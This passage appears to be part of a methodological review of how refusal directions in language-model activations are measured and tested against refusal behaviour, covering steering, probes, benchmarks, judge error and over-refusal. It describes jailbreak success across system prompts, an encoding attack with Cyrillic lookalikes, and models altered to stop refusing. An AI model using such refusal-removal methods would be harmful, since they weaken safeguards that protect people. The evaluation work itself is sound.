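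But probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A direction estimated from "I don't know" replies would therefore be a poor choice for a benchmark of harmful requests. The steering effect also varied by model family, from strong in the tuned Llama model to small in the tuned Gemma model.

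In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that reliably controls refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction controlled safety refusals about as well as two, three or five. Even five directions were not enough to control what they call general refusal, as when an instruction tells the model to turn down every request. Ablation had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent.

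This contrast may be partly due to how they estimated the directions. For safety refusals, they compared harmful with harmless prompts. For general refusals, they compared refusing with cooperative replies to the same harmless question and read the activation at the end of the reply. A vector estimated from finished replies may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

These findings are more compatible than they appear. In the models tested, a single direction can control safety refusals, but many different directions can each do this. Refusals on other grounds share part of the signal and add components of their own. None of the studies shows that a model has a unique refusal direction or establishes how many directions are needed to predict refusals, which could be more than are needed to control them. For a benchmark of harmful requests, projecting onto one direction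 estimated from safety refusals is a reasonable starting point.

### Static readouts and perturbation measures

Like a probe, a projection recorded from an unaltered model can be accurate without bearing on the model's behaviour. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), for example, a linear decoder perfectly recovered an answer that the researchers had told the model to withhold.

A perturbation measure records what happens when something changes. The simplest is displacement along the direction,

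$$\Delta = \hat r \cdot (x' - x)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after the change. The change could be a rewording of the prompt or an intervention at an earlier layer. At the layer where steering along $\hat r$ acts, the displacement is just the amount added, so it is informative only further on. It shows how far the signal moved, whether or not the reply changed.

Another measure is the change in refusal per unit of strength,

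$$\frac{R(\alpha) - R(0)}{\alpha}$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the refusal rate when the evaluator steers with strength $\alpha$. Invented model A refused 60% of requests normally and 80% after adding 1, which is a slope of 20 percentage points per unit. The slope depends on how many prompts lie near the refusal threshold. Subtracting 0.5 changed none of model D's refusals and all of model E's, although both models had refused everything beforehand. The slope also flattens once a model refuses every prompt, so small strengths are more informative than large ones.

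The third measure is the smallest strength that flips the outcome for a given prompt:

$$\alpha^*(x) = \min\{|\alpha| : \text{outcome at } \alpha \neq \text{outcome at } 0\}$$

Model A refuses when the projection exceeds 2, so a request at 1.4 flips to refusal once the evaluator adds slightly more than 0.6, and one at 3.6 flips to compliance once the evaluator subtracts 1.6. The change needed to flip the reply gives the distance to the threshold, which the projection alone can't provide, but finding it requires many replies per prompt. Some prompts won't flip before the text becomes incoherent. The evaluator should record these as exceeding the largest usable strength, because dropping them would make the model look easier to move than it is. Jiang and colleagues' Latent Vulnerability Score is a related measure.

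### Why raw scores do not compare across models

Joad and colleagues used a steering strength of 100 in Gemma 2 9B, 15 in Qwen 7B and 2.5 in Llama 3 8B to reach high refusal rates. The models' activations have different scales, so these strengths don't mean that Gemma is 40 times as hard to steer as Llama.

The raw scale of a projection can change without affecting the model's behavior. If everything added to the residual stream became ten times as large, RMSNorm would cancel the change before any layer used the activation. The replies would stay the same, but every projection would be ten times as large.

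Coordinates don't correspond between separately trained models either. Nothing makes coordinate 50 play the same role in both, and the models may not have the same number of coordinates. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 1,536, while the 14B version has 5,120. Each model therefore needs its own direction, unless they share a recent ancestor.

Standardising removes the difference in scale between models. It divides readouts by their within-group standard deviation and steering strengths by the typical activation norm. As with cosine similarity, the models' refusal thresholds can still differ. The standard deviation also depends on the prompts, because a more varied set spreads out the projections and lowers the standardised separation.

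Models may also rank the same prompts differently. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) computed internal harmfulness scores from three models on the same 100 harmful prompts and found correlations of only 0.42 to 0.54 between pairs of models. Standardising the scores would not raise these correlations, because a correlation coefficient already ignores differences in scale.

A reference model helps when the models share an ancestor, because fine-tuning often leaves their coordinates roughly aligned. The evaluator can then apply the original model's direction to its descendants or check whether a descendant's own direction has rotated. Messenger checked for rotation in a version of Gemma 2 9B altered to stop it refusing. Its separation was almost the same as the original's (4.54 and 4.66), but the cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.84 across layers and fell as low as 0.70.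 Comparing the directions therefore showed a change that was not apparent from the separation.

This approach does not work for unrelated models. As Messenger notes, a Llama model and a Gemma model would have dissimilar directions even if both were safe. The refusal threshold also remains unknown, even with a reference.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Standardised scores can look more precise than they are. Messenger used only 16 prompt pairs for each of three concepts, one of them harmful content, in 14 models from four families. To estimate the uncertainty, Messenger used the bootstrap, which draws 16 pairs at random from the original 16, allows repeats, and recomputes the separation. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. These are some of the results for harmful content:

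| Model | Estimated separation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64 to 7.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 1.39 | 0.95 to 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 0.48 | 0.52 to 1.63 |

Across the 42 combinations of model and concept, the median interval was 3.36 standard deviations wide. Five of the seven instruction-tuned models had harmful-content scores between 4.55 and 5.67, a range a third as wide as that interval. The data are precise enough to distinguish most of these models from the Llama base models, but not to rank the five.

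The estimate for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is above the top of its interval. Messenger attributes this to selection, since the method picks a direction that separates these particular pairs well and then measures the separation on the same pairs. The direction reflects chance differences in the sample as well as real ones, and both count toward the measured separation.

Measuring the separation between groups on the same prompts used to estimate the direction can greatly inflate it. Suppose harmful and harmless activations have the same distribution, with 32 independent coordinates that each have variance 1. With 16 prompts per group, each coordinate of the difference between the group averages has variance 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. The squared length of this difference vector averages 32 × 1/8 = 4, so its length is about 2. That length equals the gap between the groups' average projections onto the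 vector, so the groups appear to be about 2 standard deviations apart, even though the gap would average zero on new prompts.

Choosing the layer with the highest estimated separation adds to the bias. If 12 layers all had a true separation of 4, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would average about 5.6. In real models, coordinates and neighbouring layers are correlated, so neither figure predicts the bias in Messenger's data.

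Upward selection doesn't explain the results for the two base models, whose original estimates lie below their intervals. Resampling may have added noise to the direction, which would inflate a separation that starts near zero. The interval doesn't correct the bias. Messenger recommends reporting its lower end as the more trustworthy figure, but for both base models the lower end is higher than the original estimate.

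Held-out prompts remove the selection bias. The evaluator estimates the direction on one set of prompts, chooses the layer and position on another, and measures the separation on a third. Chance patterns that affected the estimated direction are unlikely to recur in the new prompts, so they no longer raise the score on average. With only 16 pairs, cross-validation is more practical. The evaluator makes every choice using 12 pairs, scores the other four, and repeats until every pair has been scored. Both prompts in a pair must stay together, because their shared wording could otherwise carry information from one set to the other. Messenger suggests cross-validated selection for future versions but kept the original method so that results would remain comparable.

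Held-out scoring does not remove sampling error. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it would take about 64 pairs. A direction estimated from few prompts is also noisy, which tends to reduce the held-out separation. Using the same prompts and split for every model keeps this reduction from depending on how much data each model received.

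## Measuring refusal behaviour

Testing whether the internal score predicts refusal requires a clear definition of refusal. A model can fail to help with a harmful request by declining it or by complying with a useless answer. Some benchmarks count these as the same result, while others separate them.

### Declining, useless compliance and harmful help

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people grade replies to harmful requests on a five-level scale. Level 1 is an open refusal. Level 2 is an indirect refusal, where the model seems to engage but steers away from the request. Levels 3 to 5 run from partial compliance with heavy caveats to full compliance, and all three count as harmful. The graders judged whether the model was willing to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run.

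StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, also measures the quality of the answer. According to *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a judge model rates whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was, and these ratings combine into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. A vague but willing reply is therefore harmful on the five-level scale but close to harmless on StrongREJECT, while a simple refusal count records it as an answer.

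For testing a refusal direction, the main outcome should be whether the model declined. How much harm an answer could do also depends on what the model is able to produce:

$$\text{harmful-help rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of answers that give harmful help}$$

A model that refuses 40% of requests and gives harmful help in half of its answers to the rest gives harmful help on 30% of all requests. A less capable model that refuses nothing has the same rate if 30% of its answers give harmful help.

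*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rate and functional harmfulness rate in 32 models, using 631 biosecurity requests that a safe model should decline. The functional harmfulness rate is the share of requests for which the model complied and its output passed a series of automated screens, which are computer predictions without laboratory confirmation. The Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) between the two rates was −0.05, with p = 0.79. An internal score that ranked these models perfectly by refusal rate would have had the same correlation with functional harmfulness.

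The near-zero correlation combines two opposing patterns. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests, and none of them had a harmfulness rate above 1.1%, so near-total refusal kept harm low on these prompts. Among the other 27 models, those that refused more also tended to produce more harmful output (correlation 0.47, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.73). One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet their harmfulness rates were 24.1% and 24.4%.

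Quan and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to capability. The more capable models refused some requests but were more likely to produce something functional when they complied. The researchers measured capability as the share of requests that yielded a well-formed output. This share had a rank correlation of 0.82 with harmfulness even after they controlled for refusal rate. Part of that link follows from the definitions, because only a well-formed output can count as harmful and a refused request yields no output. The positive correlation is also less certain among models that refused fewer than 10% of requests, where it fell to 0.31 (p = 0.15). Still, the study is good evidence that researchers can't use harmful help as a substitute for refusal when measuring outcomes, and that they need to control for capability when they calculate correlations across models.

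### What the benchmarks contain

Six benchmarks appear often in this research. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and JailbreakBench contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. XSTest and OR-Bench test whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, as López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety for Whom?*

| Benchmark | Requests | Usual score | Described in |
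|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests in the test set, some with accompanying context | Whether a classifier says the reply carried out the request | Schwinn and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones matched by theme | Whether a judge model says the reply complied, or refused | *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | Harmfulness from 0 to 1 | *Spectral Unforgetting* |
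| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests in finely divided topics and varied wordings | Refusal, judged by a model trained on human labels | Quan and colleagues |
| XSTest | 250 safe requests with alarming words or topics, plus unsafe ones | Over-refusal on the safe requests | López-Ávila and colleagues |
| OR-Bench | Automatically generated requests that seem toxic but are harmless | Over-refusal | López-Ávila and colleagues |

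### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark is useful here only if its results vary. If a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests, its AUROC depends on the one request it answered. If every model refuses about 99%, refusal rates vary too little for a correlation across models to be informative.

Many current models are close to that limit on plainly worded requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports violation rates near zero for most frontier models when nobody tries to bypass their refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no violations and Qwen3-Max had a rate of 0.33%, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 11.67%. Open-weight models, the ones whose internals most evaluators can measure, vary more. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), 64.3% of Qwen3-8B's replies on HarmBench were safe, compared with 89.7% of Llama 2 7B's.

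In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) checked whether older benchmarks still rank models in the same order as newly written prompts. They tested 24 models, accessing the proprietary ones in March and April 2026. The main group of 14 models scored between 85.6% and 99.3% on an existing collection of safety tests, and between 51.7% and 99.4% on the new prompts. The second range is wider partly because the researchers favoured prompts on which models disagreed. They scored each prompt's power to separate models as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that handle the prompt safely, so the score is highest when half of them do. As a precaution, they chose the prompts using different models from the ones they then ranked, and any evaluator selecting harder prompts should do the same.

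Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Ranking ten models by HarmBench score and by safety on the new prompts gave a τ of 0.64, so HarmBench is still informative about recent models. For over-refusal, τ with the ranking on the new harmless prompts was 0.60 for OR-Bench but −0.16 for XSTest, which is indistinguishable from zero. XSTest is therefore a weak basis for ranking models, though it can still reveal a drastic change in one model.

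The average of all nine tests in the existing safety collection had a τ of −0.02 with the new prompts, while the seven refusal tests alone had a τ of 0.67. The other two tests check whether the model's text contains harmful language. An evaluator should therefore compare the internal score with a refusal test rather than a published "safety" average. Readers should treat the individual scores in *SSP-Bench* with some caution, because two of its tables disagree under the same judge. Gemma 3 27B is 85.5% safe in one and 13.5% safe in the other.

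There is less evidence on the other three benchmarks. On JailbreakBench's harmful requests, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found refusal rates of 92%, 92%, 95% and 38% for four open models, so the benchmark separated one model from the rest but barely distinguished the other three. On StrongREJECT, the rate of unsafe replies may be close to zero for models with extra safety training. López-Ávila and colleagues cite published results for a version of Qwen3-8B with such training, which gave unsafe replies to 9.14% of HarmBench requests but only 0.32% of StrongREJECT requests. Deniz and colleagues did not include SORRY-Bench in their comparison, so a pilot run is the safest way to find out whether it still separates the models of interest.

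### Why harmless prompts belong in the test

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how misleading that score can be. The researchers sent JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests to four models, first in plain text and then in encoded form. The encoding replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, and a short template told the model that the request was encoded. The gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

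| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Gap | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama refused encoded harmless requests just as often as encoded harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm, while Qwen still largely distinguished between the two. Judged only by their refusals of encoded harmful requests, all four models look safe and nearly equal, and Mistral even appears to have improved, from 38% to 91%.

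The template alone can cause much of this. Putting it around ordinary, unencoded text raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 10% to 83% but hardly changed Qwen's. Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Over Tülu 3's training stages, the refusal rate on encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance, while the gap between the rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 points.

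The main comparison uses one encoding, and the size of the effect depends on which encoding is used. With a second one, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. The four models are also small. But the same problem occurs with ordinary wording. After López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests, its average rate of unsafe replies on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of XSTest's safe requests rose from 2% to 74%. Among the models Deniz and colleagues tested, those that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (Spearman correlation 0.84).

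An internal score that correlates with refusal of harmful requests may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Evaluators can check this by also testing harmless prompts, especially ones that match the harmful prompts in theme. They should report both refusal rates as well as the gap between them, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 35% of harmless ones has the same gap as one that refuses 65% and 5%.

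### How often judges are wrong

Three measures describe how accurately an automated judge detects harmful replies. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful.

The simplest judges search for phrases such as "I cannot" and count any reply without one as compliance. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that such a judge agreed with human labels only 56% of the time. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless replies, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. Both judges missed 13.2% of harmful replies.

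More sophisticated judges can also give very different results. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The published figures imply that about 270 of the replies were harmful, a true ASR of 45%. The last two columns are calculated from the same figures.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied specificity | ASR it would report |
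|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges, without tuning the prompt, so larger judges may do much better. When Gao put a single refusal sentence in front of harmful replies, these judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. This weakness matters particularly for refusal research because a judge that reacts to the opening will count as safe any reply that starts with a refusal and then complies.

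Schwinn and colleagues report worse results for specialised judges. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models, mostly to adversarial prompts. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges performed only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on the Llama model's replies, depending on the attack.

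These figures describe how judges perform on difficult replies, not ordinary ones, because the researchers labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged replies were harmful. Its counts give 22% (1,437 of 6,642), but its text gives 78%. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased, and would mean that about four in five flags were false alarms.

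### Correcting for the judge

When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the evaluator can correct the observed rate. Flagged replies are a mixture of harmful replies that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. If the true ASR is $\pi$, the observed rate is

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

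$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the observed ASR is 0.20 and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true ASR is then 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. If the specificity is 0.85 instead, the true ASR is 0.05 / 0.75, or 0.067. The true ASRs of two models with the same observed ASR can therefore differ by a factor of more than two if the judge makes more false alarms on one model's style of reply. The difference Schwinn and colleagues found between the Llama and Gemma models makes this a realistic concern.

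Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This corrects only for false positives, and precision depends on how common harmful replies are. The HarmBench classifier's precision of 0.835 comes from a set in which 45% of replies were harmful. If a safer model's true ASR were 5%, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would give a reported ASR of about 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 17%, while the full formula would recover the true 5%.

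Both corrections need human labels for replies from the models under test. Labelling only the flagged replies, as Schwinn and colleagues did, reveals false alarms but no missed cases, so the sample should include unflagged replies as well. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, it divides by 0.75, which makes the margin of error a third larger, even before adding the uncertainty in those two estimates. The same formula works for a refusal judge, with "refused" in place of "harmful".

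### Settings to fix before the test

The evaluator should fix the generation settings before looking at any results, because several of them affect refusal rates. The first is decoding, the rule for picking each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which should make replies repeatable, but small numerical differences can change them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that when greedy runs were repeated, only 12–58% of the replies were identical and 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. A difference of two or three prompts in a hundred between conditions could therefore come from this variation alone.

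Some replies start with a disclaimer and comply later, and a limit of a few dozen tokens would record many of these as refusals. For this sort of reason, *Spectral Unforgetting* sets no limit on response length. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* allows 512 tokens. Models that reason before answering need a higher limit, and the evaluator must also decide whether to leave the reasoning on. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies on HarmBench fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in thinking mode. Adding a defensive prompt in the ordinary mode raised it from 64.3% to 96.8%. The evaluator therefore has to use the same system prompt for every model, and for both recording activations and generating replies.

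Evaluators should fix both the number of samples per prompt and the rule for combining them. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one sample. If the judge's specificity is 0.95, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless samples is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Schwinn and colleagues show a case where an attack that relies on heavy resampling fell from first to last after correction for the judge's precision. Averaging the verdicts keeps the false-alarm rate from rising with the number of samples.

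Experiments that alter activations also need a coherence check, because a keyword judge counts garbled text as compliance. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* would count it as refusal, because it is instructed to treat replies that are irrelevant or only repeat the request as refusals. This choice can change the result substantially. For one encoding, many replies only repeated the request. The gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests was 69 points when the researchers dropped those replies, 17 when they counted them as refusals and 24 when they counted them as non-refusals. Incoherent or irrelevant replies should therefore have their own category, assigned by a judge who doesn't know which replies came from an altered model. Running the same intervention on everyday harmless questions shows whether the model can still answer sensibly.

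## Testing whether the signal predicts which prompts are refused

The prompt-level test checks whether a single model refuses the prompts with higher internal scores. It can easily produce a strong result that has little to do with refusal.

### The procedure

The evaluator first estimates the direction on one set of prompts and fixes the layer, token position and units. The evaluator then runs new prompts through the model and stores each score at the chosen position before letting the model reply. A judge who hasn't seen the scores records whether each reply is a refusal.

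*Risk and Refusal* (2026) has a good design of this kind. It studies how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and analyses the activations of six open-weight models. The researchers estimated each model's direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They read the score at each model's middle layer and calculated how well it separated refusals from engaged replies. All the test prompts are disclosures of suicidal thoughts, so a score that reflects only the subject can't do well. Using the middle layer in every model also avoids choosing the layer that happens to work best on the test prompts.

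When replies are sampled, a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* sampled ten replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each open-ended question and grouped the questions by how many of the replies were refusals. The score is the same on every run, so at best it predicts the probability of refusal. If a model refuses half of its prompts with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, a score that captured these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80 on single replies. The evaluator can avoid this ceiling by using the share of refusals across several replies as the outcome.

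AUROC measures only whether the score puts prompts in the right order. A logistic regression also estimates how much the chance of refusal changes with the score:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 h$$

Here $p$ is the probability of refusal, $z$ is the projection in standard deviations, and $h$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of the projection among prompts with the same label. If it is 0.69, each additional standard deviation doubles the odds of refusal, so a prompt with an 80% chance of refusal would have an 89% chance if its projection were one standard deviation higher.

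To get confidence intervals, the evaluator can bootstrap the prompts and recalculate the AUROC and $\beta_1$ on each draw. Versions of the same request should stay together in each draw because they are not independent. Other kinds of resampling can be misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used probes to predict whether answers would be correct, and measured how much the probes improved on predictions from the question text. For two of the Llama 3.2 3B results, the improvement was positive in all 30 random balanced subsamples, but both improvements were consistent with zero in a bootstrap over individual questions.

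### A high AUROC from the harmful label alone

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 2 of 100 harmless ones. A score that is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one has an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting refusal, even though it doesn't distinguish the harmful prompts the model refuses from those it doesn't.

AUROC compares every refused prompt with every answered one, which gives 92 × 108 = 9,936 pairs here. A correctly ordered pair counts as 1 and a tie as one half.

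| Refused prompt | Answered prompt | Number of pairs | Result for the label-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 8,820 | Correct order |
| Harmful | Harmful | 900 | Tie |
| Harmless | Harmless | 196 | Tie |
| Harmless | Harmful | 20 | Wrong order |

The AUROC across all prompts is (8,820 + 450 + 98) / 9,936, or 0.94. Among the harmful prompts alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

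The overall AUROC also depends little on the pairs that matter most, those comparing two harmful prompts, because they make up only 9% of all pairs. It would rise to 0.99 if the score ordered all of these pairs correctly, and would still be 0.90 if the score ordered them all backwards. The evaluator therefore has to calculate AUROC separately within the harmful prompts and, where possible, within the harmless ones.

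The test needs enough refused prompts and enough answered ones. With 90 refused and 10 answered prompts, a score unrelated to refusal would have an AUROC between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of samples. With 50 of each, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.61. Two refused harmless prompts are too few to analyse, since about 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither of them. A pilot run can identify the kinds of request that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The evaluator should choose prompts based on the pilot replies rather than the prompts' internal scores, because choosing by score could create or hide the relationship being tested.

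*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, even in a setting that weakened the models' refusals. These scores measure how well the probes recognised harm, so they are not evidence that the probes could predict refusals.

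In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a difference-in-means direction cleanly separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. But the harmless prompts the model wrongly refused overlapped with those it answered. An overall AUROC could hide this failure, because wrongly refused harmless prompts usually make up a small share of all refusals.

The choice of which prompts to contrast can help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds its direction using only harmful prompts, contrasting those the model refused with those it answered. A direction built this way still needs testing on new prompts.

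### Topic and wording as rival explanations

Restricting the test to harmful prompts removes one shortcut but leaves others. If a model refuses most requests about weapons and answers most requests about privacy, a score that reflects only the topic will predict refusals without measuring anything about the model's decision.

Topics are easy to read from activations. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify ten categories of harm at the last prompt token, using only harmful prompts. On 982 test prompts, its average AUROC was 0.937 (95% bootstrap interval 0.926 to 0.948), and it was already 0.903 at the first layer measured. A version trained on shuffled labels scored 0.497, as expected if the method creates no spurious signal. An evaluator predicting refusals could report results in the same way, but should also control for topic by adding it to the regression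 or comparing prompts within each topic.

A shuffled-label test is a weak test because it only rules out a complete lack of association. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that such a test would have supported its content probe on 14 encodings, but it claims only two after also comparing the probe with encodings the model could not possibly decode. On text the model cannot decode, an apparent signal has to come from something other than the content of the request.

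Another useful comparison is with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses this control for "I don't know" refusals. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the study's factual questions and answered 402 wrongly. A probe on the activation at the last prompt token separated these refusals from the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.

The study compared the probe with four classifiers that used features such as the question's words, its length and the year it mentioned. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than the best of them for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points higher for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was 2.2 points, which was within the variation between test folds. The comparison also slightly favours the probe because it uses the probe's best result over all layers.

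All of Qwen's refusals were of questions about events after its training cutoff, so a probe could have done well just by recognising recent topics. But on post-cutoff questions alone, the probe still beat the text classifiers by 9.6 points. Restricting the test this way is equivalent to testing within harmful prompts, and the result is good evidence that the activation contains information about the coming reply that these text features lack. The study did not test whether the same is true of safety refusals.

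### Predicting outcomes across system prompts

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports some of the strongest results for harmful requests. An operational state here is the condition that earlier context, such as a system prompt, puts the model in. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B 50 harmful requests, each with the same jailbreak text in every state. They tested the default state and five in which the system prompt described a personality, such as an open or agreeable person. These descriptions were not meant to affect safety, but the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 38% across the six states. Without the jailbreak text, it was 0% in every state.

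The researchers then trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, using the activation at the last input token. Its AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976 at the three layers tested. A similar probe for Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.908. All the requests were harmful, so the probes could not have reached these scores by separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

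The system prompts and the repeated requests might explain part of them. A score based only on the system prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.67, calculated from the published ASRs. Each request also appears six times, once per state. The paper describes its cross-validation folds as stratified but doesn't mention grouping them by request. The probe may therefore have been trained on a request in one state and tested on it in another, which would raise its AUROC if some requests succeed more often than others.

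The researchers also applied the probe to 15 role prompts written by users, such as one for an English tutor. The AUROC fell to 0.890, which is still high and shows that the probe is not limited to the five personality descriptions. But this test paired the new system prompts with the same 50 requests. Repeating the analysis with every version of a request in the same fold would resolve much of the doubt about whether the probe works on new requests.

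The study also averaged the projections within each state and compared the averages with the ASRs. In the detailed results, the correlation was between 0.952 and 0.983 for the 13B model, depending on the layer, and 0.984 for the 7B model. (The sign is positive because the probe's direction points towards compliance.)

The experiment had six states, but the p-values imply that these correlations use only five. A correlation of 0.983 has a p-value of about 0.003 with five points, which matches the paper, but about 0.0004 with six. The paper also reports a rank correlation of exactly 1 at two layers. The default state and one personality state had the same ASR of 14%, so including both would rule out a perfect rank correlation unless their average projections were also identical. The default state was therefore probably left out.

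With five points, the standard Fisher method gives a correlation of 0.983 a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.999. Across the 15 role prompts, where the researchers applied the probe without retraining it, the correlation was 0.61, with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.86. Both results suggest a positive relationship, but the second is a better guide to how well the relationship holds for unfamiliar system prompts.

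The correlation also adds less to the AUROC than it seems to, because a probe that predicts individual outcomes well will usually predict their averages too. For example, if a probe scored every successful attack 1 and every failed attack 0, its average score in each state would equal the ASR, and the correlation would be exactly 1. All the points come from a single model, so the correlation is no evidence that projections can rank different models.

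*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) held harmfulness fixed and found that a single direction only weakly separated refusing from complying, with an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.73. A full linear probe reached about 0.85 on the same 70 cases.

As in the earlier example with correlated coordinates, the direction a probe learns can differ considerably from the difference between two averages. An AUROC above 0.9 for a probe trained on outcomes therefore doesn't mean that a refusal direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts would do as well. Evaluators should report the AUROC for both directions and say which labels were used to find each one.

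### When the same content gets a different reply

Another way to hold content fixed is to present the same request in different forms. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* does this with 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B often refused them as open-ended questions but almost never as multiple-choice questions that asked for a single letter.

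The internal score, measured as cosine similarity with the refusal direction, changed with the model's likely reply more than with the hazardous content of the question. For questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended replies, the score was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for ordinary harmless prompts. The score also rose with the number of refusals among open-ended questions, but it was about the same for every group of multiple-choice questions.

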